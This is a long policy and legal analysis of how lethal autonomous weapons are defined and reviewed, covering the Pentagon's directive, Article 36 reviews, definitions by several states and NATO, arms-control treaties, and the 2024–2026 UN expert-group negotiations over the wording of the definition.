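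Officials have said much less since the revision. They repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, though one senior expert said in August 2023 that the new process had started. A law reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires that congressional committees receive yearly lists of the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, rejected, exempted by waiver or begun to review. The first list was due by 31 December 2025. The lists may have a classified annex, and there still seems to be no public count.

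The review is required by a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. Congress requires only that the Pentagon explain any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

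### What lawyers test

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to conduct a legal review of every new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This applies to weapons a state buys as well as those it develops. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only a small minority have publicly described a regular procedure for these reviews. The United States never ratified the protocol, but according to Wood and Hamilton, it has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

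A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties do for poison gas. The reviewer then checks whether the weapon is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can direct it at a military target or limit its effects. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), applies the same general tests to those systems. It would also prohibit their use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires.

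These tests do not depend on whether a weapon is autonomous. A drone that sprayed nerve gas would fail even if a person steered it throughout, while a Harpy might pass for use against air-defence radars in an empty desert.

Autonomy changes the evidence a reviewer needs. When a crew chooses the target, the reviewer can rely largely on the crew's training to keep them from mistaking a bus for a truck carrying a rocket launcher. If software chooses it instead, the reviewer needs to know how often the software confuses the two, and whether dust or heavy traffic makes such errors more common.

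Legal review matters more for an exempt weapon because no senior review follows. Many counter-drone weapons are probably exempt, since they defend bases and target equipment. In a November 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction". Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that completed legal reviews were to reach the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of its counter-drone task force. The memo leaves the legal review in place, but lawyers who want more time may now feel some pressure to hurry.

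### When an update makes a new weapon

Suppose lawyers have approved an armed drone that a crew flies and aims by remote control. The military then installs software that can recognise rocket launchers. The aircraft and its missiles haven't changed, so it isn't obvious that the military has acquired a new weapon.

If the software only draws a box around a truck and leaves the choice to the crew, the drone is still semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. But the directive requires a legal review when the armed services modify a semi-autonomous weapon, and it sets no minimum size for the modification. A legal review is warranted here because the lawyers who approved the drone assumed that people would search the video themselves, and a hurried crew may now accept whatever the software has marked.

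If the software can also fire at what it recognises, the update makes the weapon autonomous. The directive treats a non-autonomous weapon modified to be autonomous as one that officials have never reviewed, so it needs both rounds of approval unless an exemption applies.

A developer could also give a drone the ability to attack unaided but state that crews will always choose the target. The drone would then skip the senior review, because the exemption depends on intended use, and a commander who wanted to use the extra ability would have to seek approval later. Human Rights Watch mentions a similar criticism, that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The military could also introduce recognition software on unarmed platforms, which the directive does not cover, and crews might have trusted it for years by the time someone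 added missiles.

The UN draft calls for a review when a modification to an existing lethal autonomous weapon has a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This provision does not cover the drone's update, even if the update has such an impact, because the drone was not a lethal autonomous weapon beforehand. If the update makes it one, a neighbouring paragraph on acquiring and adopting such weapons would apply. If the software only draws boxes, neither paragraph applies, and the state has only its general duty under Article 36 to review "new" weapons.

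Asking whether the reasons for the first approval still hold is more useful than asking whether the drone is new. The directive's testing rules offer some help. Engineers can describe a weapon as a set of operating states, such as searching, tracking, waiting for approval and firing, and a matrix showing how it can move between them. A change to the matrix may mean testing the whole weapon again. If an update let the drone go from tracking to firing without waiting for approval, a lawyer could see that in the matrix without reading the code.

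Retraining the recognition software might not show up in the matrix, because the drone could start to mistake buses for rocket launchers while moving between the same states. Wood and Hamilton point out that even small changes to training data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. Armed forces have good reason to retrain on recent battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. The directive also requires proof, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. Quick reprogramming helps them correct faults, but each correction makes the earlier test results a little less reliable.

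The directive requires a new senior review for a modified version of an autonomous weapon that has already passed if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the original approval no longer covers them. Moving an unmodified weapon from a desert to a city does not trigger this rule, although the directive's monitoring rules may call for more testing. Neither the directive nor the UN draft specifies how much change is "substantial" or "significant". The amount of new code is a poor guide, because thousands of new lines might change only the crew's display, while a few hundred new training images could alter the weapon's choice of targets.

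Reviewers could instead approve a weapon with limits on its behaviour, such as a maximum error rate on a fixed set of test scenes. Developers could then release updates that stayed within those limits without another review, but would have to submit any that did not. This would work only to the extent that the test scenes resembled the battlefield, and the enemy would try to create conditions that the scenes did not cover.

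Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review happens during development and catches problems before engineers build on them. Firms would decide whether to consult the advisers, who would have no power of oversight. This arrangement could well save time, but an official would still have to decide when an updated weapon needed new approval.

If a weapon kept learning during a mission, reviewers would have no fixed version to test. The UN draft would have states ensure that such a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

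## How other militaries define autonomy

Even a weapon as old as the Harpy is autonomous under the American definition. Britain, France, China and Russia have proposed definitions that exclude nearly everything in service. Depending on the state, an autonomous weapon must understand its commander's purpose, rewrite its own mission, be impossible to stop, or be something other than a munition.

### Britain: understanding intent

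The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine note *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Its 2017 replacement, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, kept the idea. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* quotes the 2017 publication's description of fully autonomous weapons as machines that can understand higher-level intent and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight and control.

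A commander's intent is the result the commander wants, rather than the steps for achieving it. Suppose a commander wants to stop rockets from landing on a village. A soldier who understood this might destroy the launcher, or might block its road instead if it were parked beside a school. Software that attacks anything matching a stored image of a launcher cannot make that choice. Under the British wording, such software was not autonomous, even if it could fire without anyone's approval.

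Watts records criticism that the wording set a technical standard perhaps no machine could meet, and that it differed from many other states' definitions. According to *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, a commentary by the British campaign group Article 36, the ministry acknowledged the difference in 2017. The standard probably looks more attainable now that AI agents can turn a stated goal into a plan. But reviewers could argue indefinitely about whether such software understands the goal, so understanding is a poor test for a regulator to use.

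In 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence pressed for a change in the UK's definition. Article 36 wrote in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that pressure from the committee, campaigners and other members of parliament had probably led to the more flexible approach in a ministry concept note that year. In December 2023 a second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, recommended that the government adopt an operational definition, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*.

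The British government resisted adopting a definition. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), a speaker argued that the committee had shown that a working definition could separate fully from partially autonomous systems. The speaker added that the lack of a definition allowed the government to say that Britain neither possessed nor intended to develop fully autonomous systems. Nobody can check that statement against a particular weapon without knowing what "fully autonomous" means.

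The UK Ministry of Defence has replaced the 2017 publication with a broader one, *UK Air Power*. Britain had no official definition of an autonomous weapon at the time of the 2024 debate. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, quotes a working definition of autonomy that Britain's defence laboratory has used. It covers systems that use AI to determine their own course of action. This definition no longer requires a system to understand intent, but it would still exclude a weapon that searches for targets using simple electronics.

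### France: who sets the rules

France distinguishes lethal autonomous weapon systems (SALA in French), which it rejects, from lethal weapon systems that integrate autonomy (SALIA), which it permits. In April 2019 the armed forces minister promised that France would not field the first kind.

At the UN talks that August, France described the rejected kind of weapon as fully autonomous, meaning that it could define or alter the framework of its own mission without human validation and use lethal force without any human control or oversight. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), written for the minister, notes that such systems "do not yet exist".

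The French committee defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation, particularly those for engaging targets, and act without any assessment of the situation by commanders. With a "partially autonomous" weapon, the committee's English term for SALIA, commanders assess the situation and then assign the machine tasks within limits of time and space. Those tasks may include identifying and engaging targets. France could therefore permit a weapon that the Pentagon would class as autonomous because it picks its own targets, provided that commanders set the weapon's rules.

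The committee acknowledges that some experts consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, because a person must have programmed it to do so. A more practical problem is ensuring that a weapon stays within its framework. The committee did not want to rely only on people using the weapon properly, so it also asked for technical safeguards and certification. However, it would not rule out exceptional cases in which commanders might accept a weapon that overrode its specifications to gain an advantage, which makes the line somewhat less firm than the definition suggests.

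French politicians have used different definitions. A 2020 parliamentary report by Fabien Gouttefarde and Claude de Ganay classed as autonomous any weapon that can choose and engage a target by itself in a changing environment. *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (N° 2748)* (Pribetich, 2026) describes SALIA as weapons for which a person still makes the final decision to engage. That definition is stricter than the 2021 opinion, which lets commanders assign engagement to the machine.

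### China: five characteristics

In April 2018 China listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. Lawfare called the description very narrow, and noted that China released it only days before its delegation called for a ban. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats the list:

1. **Lethality.** The weapon carries a sufficiently lethal payload.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire execution of a task.
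3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

In 2022 China used these five characteristics to define "unacceptable" systems and suggested a treaty to prohibit weapons with all five. "Acceptable" systems may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with the law of war, and people must always keep control of them and be able to suspend them at any time.

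The proposed ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, so a manufacturer could avoid it by removing any one of them. A machine that killed indiscriminately and taught itself new abilities would fall outside the ban if it had a working off switch, though it would not count as acceptable either, because it would break the law of war. China calls its list non-exhaustive and wants more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so it may not consider the two categories final.

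### Russia: anything but a munition

The Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) quotes the definition its defence ministry was using at the time. An autonomous weapon system is unmanned equipment, other than a munition, that performs military and support tasks "under remote control by an operator", autonomously, or by a combination of the two. Read literally, this definition covers Reaper. But in the same paper, Russia opposed any discussion of drones in the UN talks and argued that existing systems with a high degree of automation should not count as lethal autonomous weapons.

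In 2024, the Russian Federation gave the UN Secretary-General a narrower definition: a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended for combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator. "Any involvement" is hard to interpret. Russia also holds that an official assigns the weapon's mission and is responsible for its use, so assigning a mission presumably does not count as involvement.

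The words "other than ordnance" in the Russian definition exclude munitions, regardless of how autonomously they select targets. The 2018 paper also listed the same excluded munitions as the Department of Defense did in 2012. But the American policy covers homing missiles and loitering munitions, which the Russian definition does not.

Russia objects to defining these weapons only by their functions. It argued in its 2018 paper that if identifying a target and giving the command to hit it were enough, the definition would cover highly automated weapons that already exist. Russia accepts a need for human control, but it counts reliability and limits on targets, area and duration as ways of exercising that control. Its 2024 submission would also allow an "upper-level control system" to intervene in place of a human operator, without requiring a person to run that system.

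### NATO: a shared vocabulary

NATO's glossary gives its members common terms, but no ban or review depends on those terms. NATO (2019) defines autonomy as a system's ability to function without outside intervention, within parameters set by its programming and in accordance with desired goals. The system must draw on acquired knowledge and "an evolving situational awareness". The definition does not mention weapons or targets, so an aircraft could have autonomy in navigation alone.

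In an older entry, from 1973, "autonomous operation" means that a unit's commander takes full responsibility for controlling weapons and engaging hostile targets, either on orders or because all communications have failed. By this definition, an air-defence battery can become autonomous when it loses all communications, even if a soldier fires every shot.

"Remotely piloted" refers to the pilot's qualifications. NATO air power centre JAPCC's *The Differences Between Unmanned Aircraft, Drones, Cruise Missiles and Hypersonic Vehicles* explains that a remotely piloted aircraft requires a pilot with the same training and certification as the pilot of a crewed one. A small drone that a soldier steers by hand for its whole flight is remotely operated but may not meet this requirement. An aircraft with a certified pilot can also have a good deal of autonomy. NATO still lists a shared characterisation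 of autonomous systems as a goal for its members.

### A munition that attacks any radar

Suppose an army sends a loitering munition similar to the Harpy over a square 20 kilometres across. It will dive on any air-defence radar that emits there during the next two hours. It has no data link, so nobody can call it back, and its software does not learn during the flight.

| Definition | Is the munition autonomous? | Deciding point |
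|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Yes | The operator selected only a type of radar |
| Britain, 2011 and 2017 | No | It follows a rule and does not understand intent |
| France, 2021 | Partially, if it has the required safeguards | It cannot change its own area, time limit or targets |
| China, 2022 | Not "unacceptable", but not "acceptable" either | It does not learn or attack regardless of target, but nobody can suspend it |
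| Russia, 2024 | No | It is ordnance |
| NATO, 2019 | Probably | It works within programmed parameters without outside intervention |

The French answer could depend on which text a lawyer uses. The 2021 opinion allows the munition to carry out the engagement, but under one of its guidelines only the chain of command may change targets or cancel a mission. Commanders could do neither after launch without a link. According to Pribetich, a person must make the final decision to engage. If that means approving each radar, the munition is not a SALIA and France would have to reject it.

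A recall link would probably make the munition acceptable to China, as long as its use complied with the law of war. The munition would still be autonomous under the American definition, though it could now qualify as operator-supervised.

The Russian answer depends on the munition destroying itself. A drone with the same software that fired a missile at the radar and flew home would not be ordnance and might well meet the definition. British safety rules use a similar distinction for another purpose. MAA (2026), a draft glossary from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, puts armed drones under that authority if they are designed to be recovered, and under the ordnance regulator if not. It says loitering munitions may be hard to classify and encourages early contact with both regulators.

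The December 2025 draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems is closer to the American position, since its definition could still cover a weapon whose target parameters a person had set.

### What a high threshold achieves

A high threshold for autonomy separates new kinds of weapons from existing ones. AI for Humanity, a French report on AI strategy, suggested a scale on which remotely operated weapons, missile defences and torpedoes would not count as lethal autonomous weapons. It argued that the public seems most worried about a machine that could adapt to any situation as a person can, and that such a scale would make discussions less heated.

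It would also let navies keep systems that shoot down incoming missiles and let armies keep guided weapons, which Russia argues are more accurate and so reduce the risk to civilians. Governments may also find it easier to give up a weapon that none of them has. The protocol on blinding laser weapons, which China proposed as a model, prohibited those weapons before armies had fielded them widely.

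Critics can reply that a rule like this regulates nothing. A 2020 report from France's Assemblée nationale found that a fully autonomous lethal weapon had no operational interest for the armed forces, so they gave up very little by renouncing it. China's ban would probably achieve even less, because a weapon that kills regardless of its target is inherently indiscriminate, and the law of war already prohibits such weapons.

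Pribetich considers the French test too formal and thinks states could get round it by building weapons just below the threshold whose autonomy they could quickly increase in wartime. Pribetich compares this, with reservations, to nuclear thresholds. The concern is reasonable because the difference between a permitted weapon and a prohibited one may be a software setting.

A lower threshold would not cover every dangerous weapon either, because even the American definition does not treat a weapon as autonomous when an operator picks the target. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Russian forces have deliberately targeted civilians with drones controlled through fibre-optic cables by operators who can see the target and abort the attack. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians in Ukraine in 2025.

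For weapons below the threshold, the French committee proposed that every mission have limits on targets, space and time, and that no partially autonomous weapon assign another a mission outside those limits without approval from the chain of command. The committee is only advisory, but its guidelines would restrict weapons that armies want. China would let each state choose the specific measures for acceptable weapons, and Russia would let each state choose the forms of human control. Under either proposal, a weapon just below the threshold would be subject only to existing international law and its own government's rules.

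## How treaties and United Nations talks have drawn the line

Governments cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is, but they have written treaties about weapons that go off without anyone deciding to fire at that moment. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions both deal with such weapons, but in almost opposite ways.

### Who sets off the mine

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A mine that a soldier detonates on command falls outside the definition, because the victim does not set it off.

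The Claymore is an American mine that sprays steel balls in one direction. The treaty allows a soldier to watch a path and set the mine off with a hand-held trigger when an enemy patrol appears, but prohibits the soldier from attaching a tripwire and leaving. The explosive and the soldier's purpose are the same in both cases, so the rule depends entirely on what triggers the explosion.

The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, but not mines that an operator detonates. This is probably as close as any arms treaty has come to separating remote operation from automatic action, and an inspector can often apply the distinction by looking at the fuse. The drafters wanted to protect people, since a mine can kill a farmer as easily as a soldier and may lie in the ground for decades. They were not objecting to automatic firing in general, since the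 treaty does not ban mines that only vehicles set off, although nobody decides to fire those either.

A rule based on what triggers a weapon would make some newer weapons easy to classify. A radar sets off a Harpy by transmitting, much as a footstep sets off a mine, whereas a Reaper crew decides when to fire. Homing missiles would be harder to classify because a person launches them, but the target's heat or noise then guides them.

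### Submunitions that find their own targets

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts a munition that meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
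- Each also has an electronic feature that makes it go dead by itself if it fails to explode.

Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell fits the exemption. It releases two submunitions, which descend by parachute while their sensors scan the ground for vehicles. When one finds a match, it fires a metal slug. The gunners choose where to send the shell, and perhaps which column of tanks to target, but the submunition selects the individual vehicle.

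The weapon is therefore lawful partly because it finds its own target, while the treaty bans a cheaper one that scatters bomblets unable to detect targets. The drafters wanted to "avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". A sensor helps reduce the area effects, and a self-destruct mechanism helps reduce the number of duds. To meet those aims, the drafters did not need to ask whether a person had selected the particular tank.

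Both treaties use a test based on what a weapon is designed to do. The negotiators who later tried to define autonomous weapons considered a similar test but did not adopt it.

### The dispute over "identify"

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries and separate protocols for particular weapons. Every decision needs consensus. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group led by a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, drafted elements of a possible instrument. The group left out mines and booby-traps because an existing protocol already covers them.

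*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces how the group's description of the critical functions changed. Much of the early wording came from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war.

| Date | What the weapon does without human intervention | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, ICRC | Acquires, tracks, selects and attacks targets | Four separate functions |
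| 2015, ICRC | Selects and attacks targets | "Select" includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking |
| 2019, expert group | Identification, selection or engagement | Joined by "or" |
| August 2024 draft | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks | Could have reached support software |
| November 2024 draft | Identify and/or select, and engage | Engagement always required |
| May 2025 draft | Select and engage | The Chair took "select" to include "identify" |
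| December 2025 draft | Identify, select, and engage | Adds a rule on target parameters |
| June 2026 draft | Identify, select, and engage | Adds an exception for targets that personnel have determined |

Each verb added to a list joined by "and" narrows the definition, because a weapon must perform every function by itself to count as autonomous. If analysts identify each vehicle on a road and software then chooses which one a drone will hit, the system is autonomous under a narrow reading of "select and engage", but not if the definition also includes "identify".

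Delegations that wanted a broad definition feared such loopholes. Those that preferred "and" worried that a broad definition would cover weapons that armies already use lawfully. According to Sari, they cited the group's 2019 conclusion as precedent, although its text says "or".

The May 2025 draft dropped "identify" in an attempt to end the argument. At the next session, many delegations welcomed the shorter wording, but others insisted that identification and selection were two distinct phases of targeting, and that merging them could blur the line between the weapons the group was discussing and those it was not.

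Part of the trouble was that delegations meant different things by "identify". Sari finds at least five meanings in the group's records. For a truck carrying a rocket launcher, the word could mean that a sensor detects something on the road, that software matches it to a stored profile of rocket launchers, or that a missile recognises the specific truck the missile's crew had chosen. It could also mean work people did before the launch, such as writing the profile, or a legal judgment that the truck is a military objective.

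The meaning of "select" was not much clearer. In 2018 Britain argued that Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, detects targets using parameters a person has set but doesn't select them by its own reasoning.

In September 2025 the ICRC proposed restoring "identify" and defining it as a system scanning its surroundings for potential targets and matching a person or object against a set profile. The ICRC had previously treated identification as part of selection. The December draft included the word but left out the definition, so the group's provisional agreement did not cover what the word meant.

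### Why setting the parameters is not enough

Restoring "identify" created a new risk. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it identifies targets without human intervention, a manufacturer could argue that its weapon does not qualify because the engineers who wrote the target profile did some of the identifying. Almost no weapon would then count as autonomous, since people always write the profile.

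The December 2025 draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems clarified that a weapon is not excluded from this category merely because a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The Harpy therefore still counts, even though a person decided which radar signals it would attack.

At the March 2026 session, some delegations objected that the rule now covered too much. Homing missiles also match what they sense to a profile, and navies and air forces have used them for decades. On 5 March the Chair added an exception, which by June covered cases where the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged by the system".

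The parameter rule and the exception have to work together. People choose the target themselves when they pick out the specific thing to be attacked, as when a crew fires a homing missile at one ship. If they only describe what may be attacked, as when a crew sends a munition to find ships of one type, they leave the choice to the machine.

The December draft would have banned only those autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with the law of war. For the others, it listed measures such as limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, along with a way to deactivate the weapon or make it self-destruct. A broad definition of autonomous weapons restricts armies less under rules like these than under a general ban, though several governments still fought hard to keep it narrow.

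### The last week of drafting

By the final session, which opened on 31 August 2026, the definition had become paragraph 25 of a draft report. The UN's disarmament office lists a separate paper of the Chair's suggestions on that paragraph alone (UNODA, 2026).

The Chair suggested writing "specific group of targets" in the exception. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), several delegations, including Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh, asked for "group of specific targets" instead, as the ICRC had proposed. Bangladesh explained that the Chair's wording could let a system choose individual targets from a broader category, whereas the alternative would require a human to have determined each one. If a commander picks out a convoy of ten trucks, the Chair's wording probably lets a drone hit any truck in the convoy, but under the alternative someone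 must have picked all ten. South Korea agreed with the Chair that putting "specific" directly before "targets" would be redundant.

Ireland thought the whole exception was a loophole, because the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. Brazil had proposed an addition that would tie the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, New Zealand and Panama supported it or found it useful. In an exchange recorded by the United Nations, another delegation objected to adding "the moment of engagement". It argued that the essential question was who had determined the target, and that personnel had already made the critical judgment by that moment.

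Both sides had a reasonable point. A definition can specify who must choose the target and leave the time since that choice to rules on how long a weapon may operate. But after enough time, the choice may no longer guide the weapon. The Pentagon's directive has the same problem when an operator selects a tank formation that then scatters.

Delegations also argued about the word "lethal". The draft kept it in the name but added that a weapon can belong to the category even when a particular use, such as a strike on an empty radar van, kills nobody. South Korea suggested inserting "with lethal force" into the main sentence to reassure states that wanted a narrower scope. Panama had already rejected a proposal to limit the paragraph to weapons that kill, arguing that the law of war protects people from injury as well as death.

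On 3 September the Chair circulated a revised report and asked delegations not to discuss paragraph 25 yet because he was "still doing some thinking on that", according to the United Nations transcript. He had also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it implied a treaty.

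### Capability against intention

Hours before the group adopted the report, the Chair read out the understandings on which the group had based its work. The United Nations transcript of his statement is unofficial and was generated by speech-recognition software, but the main points are clear enough.

The Chair explained that paragraph 25 is framed in terms of capability, and that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. It "does not turn on the purpose for which a system was designed", or on the system's primary function. The group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them. Ireland, for one, had warned during the week that "designed to" would be another loophole. (The transcript renders the phrase as "design 2".)

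He also explained that, under the exception, a "specific group of targets" is one that personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they specify only a category or class of targets, the system determines which objects within it to identify, select and engage, so the weapon still falls within the definition.

The UN and American positions on what counts as a target group are now very close. Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, too, a particular formation counts but a whole class of targets does not. The positions differ more on weapons that can do more than their owners want. The directive's test is what a weapon is "intended to" engage, so a plan to always let the crew choose the targets can exempt a drone from senior review. Under the UN text, that plan would make no difference because the test is what the drone is capable of.

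Capability is the better test for an outsider, who can examine a drone and its software more easily than an army's intentions. It also removes the incentive to understate a weapon's autonomy. But capability is a matter of degree when a software update can add it. A remotely operated drone with a good camera and processor might be able to find and attack targets by itself after an update that takes an afternoon, and the Chair's understandings do not specify whether it counts as "capable" before the update or only afterward. Judging the weapon as fielded is probably the only workable reading, because otherwise almost any modern armed drone would count as capable.

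The exception also makes the definition depend partly on how a weapon is used, although it is supposed to depend on capability. The exception applies when personnel determine the target of an attack, so the same drone could fall outside the category when a crew sends it to destroy one particular truck and inside it when they send it to look for trucks. This causes few problems for rules about how to conduct an attack, but it is more awkward for lawyers reviewing a purchase, who have to classify the drone before any crew has decided how to use it. The sensible course would be to treat the drone as autonomous if it can be used that way.

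In a September 2025 working paper quoted by Sari, the United States described an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "initiate and execute all actions necessary to engage the target" without an operator. It excluded missiles that lock on after launch, because the operator generally fires them where he or she expects them to find the target "the operator intends to strike". So although the main definition concerns capability, the exclusion depends on what the operator intends and expects. Under the Chair's wording, the operator must have determined the target. Whether the operator has done so may depend on how crowded the water is, as with the Pentagon's rule on such missiles, and neither that rule nor the Chair's understandings specify how confident the operator must be.

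### Is selection always shared?

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, would drop the list of three verbs. He starts from how armed forces choose targets. In NATO's process for planned attacks, the alliance's governing council first approves the sets of targets that planners may consider. Staff find candidates, check the intelligence and assess whether each one is a lawful target. A commander ranks and approves them, and the attacking unit must confirm that it has found the right target. Each step narrows the choice, so no single step can be called selection.

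An autonomous weapon does some of the later filtering of targets. If a commander sends a loitering munition to find rocket launchers in a valley, people have already chosen the category, the valley and the time. The munition then finds a truck, matches it to the profile and commits to attacking it, so people and the machine have both helped select that truck. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, and that a definition should therefore focus on how people and the machine divide the work.

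The weapons that matter legally lie between the two ends of Sari's range. At one end is a weapon that would carry out the whole process, from discovering a target to approving it, which he considers unrealistic for now. The usual candidate is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a loitering munition that a UN panel linked to attacks in Libya in 2020 and described as having a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that even if the panel was right, that would not show that the munition had developed and validated its own targets. At the other end are weapons that perform no selection because they go to a target people have already picked.

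The argument means that a manufacturer can't show a weapon is not autonomous merely by proving that people helped choose the targets, because people always do. It also explains why the dispute over "and" and "or" lasted so long. If people do all of the selection, they have preselected the target and the exception applies. They have in effect preselected it too if they do all of the identification, including the final confirmation of each truck.

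However, every weapon involves a division of labour, even one that a person steers by hand, so that division alone cannot show where to draw the line. Sari therefore draws it by whether people determined the specific target, a criterion he takes from the exception in the June draft. The Pentagon and the Chair already use a similar test, so his proposal would considerably change the wording of the definition but have little effect on how most weapons are classified.

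The line between a specific target and a class of targets is also blurry. Suppose a scout saw a rocket launcher beside a barn an hour ago, and a commander tells a munition to attack any launcher within 50 metres of the barn. The order describes a class of targets, but the class probably has one member. If the commander widens the circle to five kilometres, it may contain several launchers. Sari accepts that a homing missile gradually becomes an autonomous weapon as its search area grows. Classifying it then requires estimating how many possible targets are in the area, which nobody can do by inspecting the missile.

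Mines are another difficult case for Sari, who regards them as typically outside the category because they react to a stimulus and make no comparison. That is true of a mine triggered by a pressure plate, but the American CAPTOR sea mine used sound to detect submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. It applied criteria to possible targets, which is most of what Sari means by selecting.

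Sari also believes that a broad meaning of "select" would cover systems in which a person merely rubber-stamps targets that software proposes. This isn't clear, because someone who approves each target, however hastily, has arguably determined it, and Sari wants to keep the exception for cases in which a person determines the specific target.

### What a person can check before launch

Sari's argument is stronger when he applies it to a legal duty. Under Additional Protocol I, those who plan or order an attack must do everything feasible to check that its targets are military objectives. He argues that this duty concerns the actual object, since someone can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object on the road is a launcher or a lorry. If a munition finds its target after launch, nobody can have finished checking that target before launch.

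The ICRC takes a different view of the timing. It defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention", and holds that people must make the legal judgments about an attack. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they have to judge beforehand every strike that could occur in the area while the weapon is active. The ICRC therefore wants limits on target types, duration and area. A commander can judge the possible strikes much more reliably for an hour over an empty valley than for a day over a city.

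Sari objects that this position, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. If only people may verify a target, and they cannot verify one that nobody has found, no autonomous weapon could meet the requirement. He would let a machine do some or all of the verification when it can meet the legal standard, for instance by holding fire whenever its confidence in a match falls below a set level. People would remain responsible for relying on the machine.

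The ICRC has a fairly good reply for narrow missions. The law requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify targets, and in a stretch of sea with only warships, a commander may know before launch that anything the weapon finds will be a lawful target. The reply weakens as civilians become more likely to be present. Whichever view of the law one takes, it is then hard to avoid Sari's question of whether the machine can distinguish a launcher from a lorry well enough.

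### An agreement to "elaborate"

The Chair later told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday. The Chair had suggested that the group "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice of talking past midnight without changing the official date.

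Türkiye recorded its reservations before the report was adopted without a vote. It regarded paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. It took the word "must" in the report to reflect only the obligations each state already had, and Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It did not accept that references to human judgment and control set a new legal standard or required constant direct control of a weapon. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. A government with these reservations can accept almost any definition, because very little of what it has agreed to depends on the definition.

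Austria called the outcome "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted to negotiate a protocol based on the agreed elements. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

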